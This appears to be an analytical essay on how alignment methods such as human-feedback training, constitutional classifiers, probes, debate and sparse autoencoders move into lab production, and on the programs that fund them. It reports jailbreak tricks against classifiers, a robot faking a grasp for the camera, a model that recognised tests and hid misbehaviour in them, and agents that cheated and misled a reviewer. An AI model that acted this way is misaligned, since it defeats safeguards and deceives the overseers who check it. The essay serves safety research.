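Reinforcement learning is difficult to use when nobody can write down a formula for the behavior to reward. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind asked people to watch pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or a game and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. It gives each clip a score r, and the chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is taken to be:

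e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

A reward model scores clips of a robot's behavior to predict which ones people will prefer. If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match people's choices. The robot then practices against the reward model, so nobody has to watch every attempt. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips this way from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour.

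OpenAI extended the method to language in stages, starting in 2019 with a 774-million-parameter model, then moving to summaries of news and forum posts, and then to GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers. They preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The extra training for the largest version took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. The trained models did worse on some standard tests of reading and translation, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. OpenAI greatly reduced this loss by mixing in some of the kind of text used in the original training.

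These models became the default for OpenAI's paying customers in January 2022, four and a half years after the first experiments, and ChatGPT followed that November. Christiano and Jan Leike co-wrote both the 2017 paper and the 2022 one, although Leike had changed employers in between, so the method did not depend on outsiders to adopt it. Labs have since used AI judges for many of the comparisons, as Anthropic began doing in 2022, and have added training on tasks that a program can check.

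The 2017 experiments also exposed a weakness in rewards that depend on what a rater can see. One simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. The same thing can happen with code or scientific arguments as models take on work that raters can't easily check. Debate and weak-to-strong generalization are both attempts to solve this problem.

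### Classifiers trained on written rules

Training on human feedback makes a chatbot less likely to help someone build a weapon, but users can often get around this training with a prompt called a jailbreak. The worst are universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any question in a field. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, added separate models that monitor the conversation and block it if necessary.

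The researchers began with a "constitution", a list of permitted subjects, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote requests and answers about both kinds of subject. The researchers had these translated, reworded and disguised with known jailbreaks, then trained two classifiers on the results. One screens the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

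Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its constitutional classifiers, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got the protected model to answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But this version also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version blocked more than 95% of test attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that a participant in a bug bounty (a contest that pays people for finding flaws) found one universal jailbreak against this version.

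Anthropic put classifiers of this kind into production in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, about four months after the paper. Its safety policy required stronger protection for any model that might help people with basic technical training make such weapons, and the company couldn't rule this out for the new model.

In the first design, the output classifier checked the answer without the question, and attackers learned to exploit this flaw. They could tell the model to answer in riddles or to call a chemical by the name of a food flavoring. Others scattered a forbidden question across a piece of computer code and told the model to put it back together. Such tricks also made the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026)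 fixed the flaw with a classifier that checks the answer together with the question, then looked for ways to reduce the computation it required.

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, with separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
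| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost fell greatly. If the previous generation here added about as much to running costs as the 2025 system did, the final version adds less than 1%.

The other improvements are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the new design. The two intermediate systems also refused less than the final one. The claim that the final system is the hardest to break depends on the discovery of only one weakness in 198,000 attempts. If the system were as easy to break as the previous generation, that many attempts would still turn up one weakness or none about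 12% of the time. The contests also differed in their questions and rewards, and experts working outside them found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade.

Anthropic was still using classifiers in its defenses in late 2026. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company ran bug bounties against its biological-weapons classifiers from April to September and built an automated attacker to compare with the human participants. In October it said it had met its goal of having the attacker match what the participants could find together. A defense like this needs somebody to keep attacking and repairing it for as long as it is in use, unlike a finished piece of hardware.

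### Probes

The probe in the last row of the table made most of the final saving possible. As a language model reads or writes each token (a word or part of one), it produces a long list of numbers, x, that represents what it is processing. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

score = w·x + b

A high score means the activity resembles what the model produced on harmful examples. The model already computes x, so the probe adds only this sum. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

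Getting a probe to work during a live conversation required changes to its training and scoring. Two answers can begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one of them may become harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe to predict the ending from the opening, and so to give that harmless paragraph a score near 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight in training to the passages the probe already scored as most harmful, so it could rate the opening as harmless without penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time, because otherwise one odd word could end a conversation.

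Kramár and colleagues faced a related problem with long prompts to Gemini. In an invented example, a prompt has 10,000 tokens, of which 20 are harmful and score 5, while the rest score −1. The average is about −0.99, almost the same as for a harmless prompt, but the highest score is 5. One of their designs uses the highest score, and another uses the highest average over any ten tokens in a row, which is less sensitive to a single odd word. The two companies' probes are otherwise rather different, since Google's reads one middle layer of the model and only the prompt, while Anthropic's reads every layer and the answer as well.

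Anthropic tested its version on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on January 1, 2026. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combined their scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe. The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. Google had deployed probes in Gemini by January 2026. OpenAI now uses them to watch for misbehavior by its own models inside the company. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system in which probes form "Layer 0", below a reviewing model, AI investigators and human responders.

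Researchers published the first linear probes in 2016 to learn what the layers of a neural network were doing. Probes reached production about ten years later, but it would be misleading to count most of that time as time spent in the valley of death, because for most of the decade no company had a chatbot dangerous enough to need constant screening. Once labs were paying for expensive classifiers, probes went from promising experiments to production in a year or two.

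Using probes in production doesn't establish how well they work. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood, and that some of the most useful could get worse as AI develops.

### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed having two copies of a model debate each other so that people could judge answers they couldn't check themselves. They hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing it.

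The argument for debate is partly that it reduces how much a judge has to check. Suppose a claim rests on three smaller claims, each of which rests on three more, for ten levels. Checking everything at the bottom would mean checking 59,049 claims. In a debate, the opponent picks the claim it thinks is false at each level, so the judge follows a single path of ten steps. This works only if the opponent can find the false claim. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a dishonest debater could sometimes build an argument so tangled that neither side could locate the mistake, even if both knew there was one.

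In the toy demonstration of debate, the judge was a program that recognized handwritten digits from only six pixels of each image. It was right 59% of the time when the pixels were random and 89% of the time when two debaters took turns choosing them. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tried debate with language models, using questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges answered 88% correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The same year Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks. It helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On mathematics, coding and other subjects where the judge was simply the weaker reasoner, it gave no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

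That result suggests that debate stalled mainly because of technical difficulty. Debate's benefit is least clear when the judge lacks ability rather than access to a document, and the judge will lack ability when AI systems outgrow their supervisors. The theory was still changing seven years after the first paper. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, where Irving became chief scientist, proposed a new form of debate to deal with tangled arguments.

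The compute that debate requires probably matters too. Three rounds between two debaters add six speeches to every answer that needs a score, and a training run needs many scores. But labs now let models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which also takes a lot of compute, so they would probably use debate if it clearly produced better models.

The case that debate lacked an owner is weaker. Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind and then joined a government institute that has no commercial model to train. Such moves can leave a method with nobody to develop it, but Google DeepMind had a team working on debate after he left, and the team's own results gave it little reason to hurry. A simpler method related to debate got closer to production. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model to point out errors in code and found that people using it did better than people working alone 60% of the time.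 The company said it had begun adding such critics to the process of rating its models' answers.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

OpenAI's Superalignment team introduced weak-to-strong generalization in December 2023, using a model about as capable as GPT-2 in place of the human supervisor and GPT-4 as the student. A training method that let GPT-4 keep its confident answers when they conflicted with the weaker model's labels closed nearly 80% of the performance gap between the two models on ordinary language tasks. Plain training on the weaker model's labels closed only about 10% of the gap when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

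The second of these tasks would be the most useful to a lab, because a model that predicts which answers people prefer can supply the reward in training. Wen and colleagues' AI agents later did well on this task with small models, but one of the agents' methods then failed on Claude Sonnet 4. The first paper had already shown that success on simpler tasks did not reliably predict success on this one.

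The method had no owner for a time after OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, five months after the paper. By then OpenAI had published code and offered $10 million in grants for outside research on aligning superhuman systems, including work on this method, but the grants didn't include access to production training. Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, moved to Anthropic and was later one of the researchers behind the Sonnet trial. The handoff depended on one person changing jobs and may have delayed the method by a year or two.

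Even so, the Sonnet result makes technical failure the best explanation for now, though it was only one trial.

### Sparse autoencoders

The numbers inside a language model are hard to read because a single number rarely stands for a single idea. According to the usual explanation, called superposition, the model has more ideas to represent than numbers to represent them with, so it spreads each idea over many numbers. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It is a small network that turns the list of numbers x into a much longer list f, in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x from f as well as it can. Training makes this sum as small as possible:

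(difference between x and the rebuilt x)² + λ × (sum of the entries in f)

The first part penalizes lost information, and the second penalizes using many entries at once. A larger λ gives a list that is easier to read but less complete. Ideally, each entry, or "feature", stands for one recognizable thing, such as a place or a type of programming error.

Two groups showed in 2023 that sparse autoencoders could extract features from small language models. One was at Anthropic, and Hoagy Cunningham led the other, outside the labs. He later joined Anthropic, where he led the work on probes for the new classifiers. By May 2024, about eight months after the work on small models, Anthropic had extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. For a day it let the public talk to a version with one feature turned up, which brought every conversation around to the Golden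 Gate Bridge. The method had plenty of funding and several companies willing to develop it, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind were also training sparse autoencoders.

The autoencoders left out too much. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that when researchers replaced a model's activity at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model usually did no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. He thought many people had missed this because papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small. OpenAI reported a similar loss for its GPT-4 autoencoder, equivalent to cutting training compute roughly tenfold.

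An incomplete picture could still be useful for monitoring, since a monitor only has to read the model's activity and doesn't have to replace it. But Google DeepMind found in 2025 that linear probes, an older and simpler method, were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in kinds of prompts that weren't in the training data. Probes also take far less computing to train. Training Google DeepMind's full set of autoencoders for its small open models took about 15% as much computing as training the 9-billion-parameter model among them.

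Sparse autoencoders did find a use in audits. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, the rate of misaligned behavior in its existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognizing tests and behaving well in them. When researchers subtracted a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Finding that pattern didn't require a sparse autoencoder, but Anthropic used autoencoders in the same audit to see which features had grown stronger during training.

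In that post, the Google DeepMind team also announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering of neural networks toward problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic's team, which for most of its history had tried to decompose models completely into parts that people could understand, described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported that the team now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because models increasingly reason without writing it down, so reading what they write catches less. Lindsey added that tools for translating internal activity into text now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, although they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defense.

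One such tool, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), keeps part of the idea behind sparse autoencoders. It also converts a model's activations into something readable and then rebuilds them, but the readable part is a passage of English. One copy of the model writes the description, a second copy tries to reconstruct the activations from it, and both train until the reconstruction is good. This training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their accuracy by other means. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

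Work on sparse autoencoders continues, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a new version and calls them a valuable tool. But Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. In one well-known image model, he found that ordinary improvements to the architecture made 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, when almost none had been before. He presents his argument as a working hypothesis, but if it holds for language models, researchers could mostly have avoided the problem that sparse autoencoders were meant to solve.

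### Does commercial value decide?

A common explanation for why some alignment methods reach production is that labs adopt the ones that also improve the product. Human feedback fits this explanation very well. It made users prefer a small model to one more than a hundred times its size, and it used a few percent of the computing.

Constitutional Classifiers reached production even though they make the product slightly worse. They cost money to run and sometimes refuse harmless requests. But Anthropic's policy wouldn't have let it sell Claude Opus 4 without strong safeguards, so the classifiers were worth roughly what the company stood to earn from the model. Any company also has an interest in not selling a chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon.

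Probes were valuable because they made this protection cheaper. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion a year running models that need screening. At the 2025 rate of 23.7%, classifiers would add $237 million a year. With probes, screening would cost 3.5% as much, or about $8 million, saving about $229 million. That would pay for many trials at the $5 million assumed earlier, even if customers never noticed the difference.

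If commercial value includes permission to sell and savings on safeguards, it explains why all three methods reached production, but the explanation also becomes hard to disprove. Weak-to-strong generalization shows that commercial value is not enough. A way to train models beyond the ability of the people who rate them would be very valuable to any frontier lab, but this method didn't reach production, because it didn't work on Sonnet. Commercial value may well be necessary, since none of the six methods reached production without it, but six hand-picked cases can't establish that.

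Some researchers deliberately pursue alignment methods that labs have their own reasons to adopt. AE Studio, a company that funds alignment research with its consulting profits, prefers methods with a "negative alignment tax", which make a model both safer and more capable. In *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* (Rosenblatt, 2025), its chief executive compares such work to military-grade engineering. A method like this is worth nearly as much to the lab as to society, so a lab will scale it without a subsidy or a rule requiring it.

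The objection is that the strategy pushes alignment research toward capabilities. Researchers who want their work adopted will choose problems that labs already want to solve, and the results may bring dangerous systems closer. Human feedback is the usual example, because it helped make language models a mass product, which drew enormous investment into the field. Christiano defended the work in 2023, arguing that companies would soon have found other ways to make chatbots useful, so the method hadn't sped up progress by much, and that researchers had to get past the simple approach before they could study the harder problems it leaves open. His argument about timing can't be tested directly. It is plausible, because several labs were already training models on examples of good answers, but a delay of even a year might have mattered.

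One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made a related criticism, that much of the field had settled for small improvements and was "not even aspiring to be the type of thing that could solve misalignment". The commenter added that this wasn't mainly aimed at the team's new direction. Both companies' new priorities do favor near-term results, though more for catching misbehavior than for making models more capable. For example, a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks does very little to improve Gemini's capabilities.

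Commercial value and timing overlap in the six cases, so it is hard to tell which explains why some methods reached production. Those methods addressed problems that labs had at the time, such as unhelpful answers and dangerous requests. Debate and weak-to-strong generalization are meant for systems that people can no longer supervise, so there was little to sell and no realistic place to test them. Even a lab with no interest in profit might have scaled the methods for existing problems sooner.

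## Programs that could carry alignment methods further

Outside programs can make a lab more likely to try an alignment method, though they can't put one into Claude or Gemini themselves. They can fund the tests that come before a full-scale trial, give researchers access to large models, hire a team to do the engineering, or give labs a stronger reason to want the result. Most of these programs are young, so there is more evidence about what they fund than about what they achieve.

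### Grants from governments and labs

The Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), addresses the funding gap. It began in July 2025 with about £15 million from governments, charities and companies. By February 20, 2026, the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first round drew more than 800 applications, of which 101 were shortlisted and 60 won grants, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Divided among 60 projects, £27 million is about £450,000 each.

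The Alignment Project's funding rules mostly suit first results. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) offers £50,000 to £1 million per project and recommends that projects last 6 to 24 months. A team can deliver a prototype, but a research paper is also enough. Every project has to pass tests of innovation and "actionability". The first could be a problem for a team that wants to spend two years making somebody else's method work on a bigger model, though the second might help that team. Projects can ask for more money later, but they aren't guaranteed to get it.

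The projects vary in how close they are to use. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli plan to test a more predictable training algorithm "at meaningful scale", which is closer to middle-stage work. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system meant to be safe by design. Safety by design is one of the subjects that Delaney and colleagues expected to progress slowly without outside money.

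The project can also provide cloud computing and credits for using commercial models, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Neither lets a team change how a lab trains its models. OpenAI and Anthropic are funders, so they will probably hear about good results, but funding the project doesn't commit them to trying what it produces.

It is too early to judge the results, since the longest of the first grants could run into 2028. An evaluator could eventually compare the 60 winners with the 41 shortlisted projects that did not win. That comparison would be weaker evidence than Howell's study of energy companies, because reviewers presumably chose the proposals they thought best, and not all of the 41 came close to winning.

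In February AISI said it would open applications for a second round in the summer. It now says it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. So a team that finishes a successful toy demonstration next year can't count on the same funder for the next stage, where Ford and his colleagues would expect it to get stuck.

The labs have a smaller fund of their own, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which has raised a little over $10 million from four labs and several philanthropists since October 2023. Its second round gave just over $5 million to 11 projects chosen from more than 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Most of these projects measure dangers. SecureBio, for example, tests whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could lead to large-scale harm. Apollo Research's monitor,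 which checks agents for scheming without looking at their internal activity, is the closest to a method that a lab could deploy.

The forum plans to spend the rest of the fund on narrow projects that remove urgent bottlenecks. Scaling up an alignment method could qualify, but at the $5 million per trial assumed earlier, the fund's entire budget since 2023 would pay for only two trials.

A third program comes closer to paying for the test between a toy demonstration and a lab trial. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training open-weight models. That is a twentieth of the $1 million assumed earlier for such a test, and it covers only computing. Still, it could be enough to show that many methods don't work before anyone spends more on them.

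### Fellowships and shared models

Fellowships address the handoff gap by bringing outside researchers into contact with lab staff. MATS, a program in Berkeley, pairs people early in their careers with experienced mentors, some of whom work at frontier labs. The Anthropic Fellows Program has outsiders work with the company's researchers for several months.

The study of AI agents that develop alignment methods came out of the Anthropic program. Its first author, Chen Yueh-Han, was a fellow, and one of the experiments involved training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, access that a grant from the Alignment Project could not have bought.

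A fellowship can also give an outside method an advocate inside the lab, which such methods usually lack. But fellows tend to work on questions that interest their mentors, so the programs do less for a university method that nobody at the lab likes. The programs' results are also hard to interpret, because many fellows would have done well anyway, and counts of their papers and jobs don't measure whether a lab put a method into use.

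Shared facilities help with methods that need a large model but not one from a particular company. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), led by Northeastern University with $9 million from the US National Science Foundation, keeps large open models running on shared computers. A researcher writes a short program that specifies which of the model's internal activity to read or change. NDIF runs the program on its copy of the model and returns the results.

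This lets many groups test their ideas on one shared copy of a model that none of them could afford to run alone. A model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes, which would not fit in the combined memory of ten 80-gigabyte processors.

Like open weights in general, NDIF is mainly useful for probes and other methods that work on a finished model, and it can't supply real users' conversations. A probe that works there has passed a harder test than a toy demonstration, but a lab would still have to adapt the probe to its own model and traffic.

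### Teams built for one task

A focused research organization (FRO) is a nonprofit team formed to finish one engineering task, usually building a tool or dataset that other scientists need. Adam Marblestone and colleagues made the case in Nature in 2022 for using FROs on tasks too large for a university group and not profitable enough for a company. An FRO lasts around five years and has a budget in the tens of millions of dollars and a full-time staff. They work toward agreed milestones and don't need a stream of original papers to keep their jobs. At the end, the organization closes or passes its product to somebody who will maintain it.

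Marblestone's nonprofit, Convergent Research, has started several FROs since 2021. One, E11 Bio, is trying to make it much cheaper to map the connections in a brain. Another develops Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Lean is now widely used, but it began at Microsoft in 2013 and already had many users when its FRO opened ten years later, so its popularity is weak evidence that the FRO model works. The FRO added a full-time team to work on software that many mathematicians relied on but no mathematics department had a duty to maintain.

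Few focused research organizations (FROs) have reached the end of their planned lives, and nobody has compared them with similar projects that narrowly missed becoming FROs. The case for them rests mainly on the argument that they fill a gap, along with some promising technical work.

Scaling an alignment method could suit an FRO, because the task ends once the method works on a model of a given size or is shown not to. An FRO could also run the lottery described earlier, in which a funder tries to scale 20 methods drawn at random. Testing them on medium-sized public models, at $1 million each, would cost $20 million, a normal FRO budget. Trials inside a frontier lab, at $5 million each, would cost $100 million and need the lab's cooperation. Before hiring anyone, the founders should get a lab to promise to try whichever methods pass, much as the Pentagon's new awards for small businesses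 require a buyer's commitment in advance.

The existing organization closest to such a program is Resolution, formerly called Sequent, which has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of this depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the group needs. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of the debate method, founded Resolution with others from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that applies mathematical learning theory to alignment. Resolution hopes to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

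Resolution is well funded and works on some unfashionable methods, and it plans to make grants to other researchers too. It aims to find more reliable ways of aligning AI, or to show why that is hard. But it isn't an FRO, and it has no duty to take other people's methods into production. The grant is only about a third of 1% of what OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026.

Labs could instead share the work among themselves. In the earlier example, a method costs $5 million and is worth $4 million to each of three labs. If they split the cost equally, each would pay about $1.7 million, less than the method is worth to it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways for labs to cooperate, including pooling computing power and exchanging alignment methods.

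Antitrust law may discourage labs from sharing their methods. Competitors that share sensitive information or agree to delay products can attract a regulator's attention, and Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of this can stop useful cooperation. In 2024, Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on what is allowed. Felstead suggests that Congress could adapt existing legal protections for joint research. This reform might take little effort, but it would help only if labs want to share their methods.

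### Requirements to show evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The practice began in British nuclear regulation in 1965, and other dangerous industries later adopted it. If a lab has to make a safety case before it can continue, methods that supply good evidence become more valuable to it. Safety cases can therefore create demand for these methods without anyone having to pay their developers.

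In an earlier example, a lab valued a method at $10 million but needed it to be worth about $16.7 million to justify a trial. Suppose that weak evidence could delay the lab's next model at a cost of $200 million, and that the method would cut the chance of a delay by ten percentage points. That would add $20 million to the method's value, bringing it to $30 million, and the lab would go ahead with the trial. Anthropic put Constitutional Classifiers into production for a similar reason, because its own policy required strong safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

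OpenAI moved in this direction in 2026. It says that when it introduced its Astra model, it began monitoring everything the model did, including its written reasoning, and required the model to pass alignment tests before more employees could use it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, stated that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that AI is harder to reason about than aircraft or nuclear plants.

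On November 18 OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and again before release. Because these reviews can hold up a model, they create demand for better evidence and give developers a deadline for producing it. The amount of demand depends on how strict the reviewers are. OpenAI writes the rules and applies them to itself, so it could accept weak evidence when it is under pressure to release a model.

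Regulation adds some outside pressure. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May to show how its practices meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's AI Act. The framework covers released models and, in some cases, models used only by OpenAI's staff that might get around human oversight. The European law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report their findings. But such rules largely leave the choice of methods to the company, so a lab can comply with the methods it already has unless the regulator finds them inadequate.

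Safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that most proposed safety cases for AI try to justify a finished model just before its release. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. A case written at the end can turn into "paper safety", a document justifying a decision the company has already made.

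Their criticism affects which alignment methods would benefit. A safety case written just before release creates demand for tests, monitors and filters, which a lab can apply to a finished model. It creates little demand for methods that change how the model learns, because training is already over. A case begun before training would create demand for both kinds of method. OpenAI's September guidelines apply to training runs, so they partly answer the criticism, provided the reviews can change how a model is trained as well as whether training continues.

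### AI agents that develop the methods

Automation addresses a different shortage, that of skilled researchers' time. If AI agents can invent and test alignment methods cheaply, more methods will get past the toy stage, and labs will have better candidates to choose from.

The study of ten alignment problems mentioned earlier tested this. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives a revised account of it. For each problem, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would choose an idea, describe it in a short paper before seeing any results, and write the code. A monitoring model checked that the code didn't use test questions or copy the behavior of a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open model and shared the score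 with the other agents.

A method's score is the share of the gap to perfect behavior that it closes, much as in the weak-to-strong experiments. Each problem had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three tests has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%.

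| Problem | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method | Size of the larger model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 2 times |
| Deception | States things it has reason to know are false | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% | 2 times |
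| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | 57% | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7 times |
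| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2 times |

For deception, the agents worked on a version of Google's Gemma 2 with about 2 billion parameters. The researchers then applied the best method to the 9-billion-parameter version, and it again reduced deception on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers had used this test to choose among the leading methods, which slightly favors the winner. But the method also did well in separate audits, in which another model invented new situations to provoke bad behavior.

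A 9-billion-parameter model is still far from the frontier. Chen and colleagues also had 12 agents work for a week directly on a 32-billion-parameter model and another 12 on a 72-billion-parameter model. Each group reduced all ten problems at the same time. Like the test on Claude Opus 4.8, this is evidence that agents can do useful work on larger models, but not that methods transfer from small models to larger ones.

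For comparison, 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents cost about $960 for 48 hours, excluding the chips they used for training, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

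The comparison was uneven, as the researchers acknowledge. The people got one attempt each and never saw a result, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem and kept the best. The highest of that many noisy scores will partly reflect luck. In a more informative test, 30 new runs started from a human idea, and in another 30 the agents chose their own. The two groups did about equally well, so the agents didn't seem to need a person to suggest a starting idea on these problems.

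All ten methods also made the models worse at following precise instructions, and five of them lowered the score by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The best method against reward hacking lowered the score on school mathematics problems by 10 points. These methods still passed the check on general ability because it had too few questions to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. A product-training team would probably reject a method that did this much damage, so the agents' methods would need more work before they were ready for a real model.

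A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, agents resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts.

### What automation leaves undone

All ten problems had tests before the agents started. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry about the parts of alignment research without a clear measure of success. People would have to judge that work themselves, and they might accept a convincing safety assessment that was badly wrong, even if the agents weren't trying to deceive anyone. A lab could then release a misaligned model by mistake. Safety cases carry the same risk, since a lab that has to produce evidence will be tempted to let agents write it.

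Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such work, and that some dangerous behavior may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each test would take far longer than the half hour of training they allowed. Irving, who co-wrote the warning with Bowkis, is now betting at Resolution that better theory will make automated research easier to check, because a proof can rule out errors that many experiments would miss.

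*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, raises a more general objection. It argues that the main limits on alignment research are structural, and that automated research will achieve little unless institutions build the capacity to use it. It rejects the view that researchers' capability is the main limit, and that better AI will therefore speed up the work just as the dangers grow. Some forecasters have concluded from that view that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

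The experiments support part of this. The agents succeeded after people had chosen the problems, checked the tests, provided the chips and set up a way to share results. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared results from a run on sycophancy, the best score fell from 23% to 17%, but they tried this only once. The agent that improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 needed Anthropic to give it the model.

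But the claim in the paper's title is too strong for the early stages. In the weak-to-strong experiments, agents got much further in five days than two people had in seven, with much the same tests available, so skill and time were clearly limiting progress. The structural argument is stronger for the stages after a method works on a small model.

Suppose it takes three months to find a method and nine months to get it through a lab's trials, reviews and release schedule. Agents that found methods instantly would cut the total from twelve months to nine. If the lab could try only four methods a year, a thousand new candidates would help it choose better ones, but it would still try four. Agents could raise that number only if they also took over some of the lab's engineering and testing, and the lab would have to trust them with its training system.
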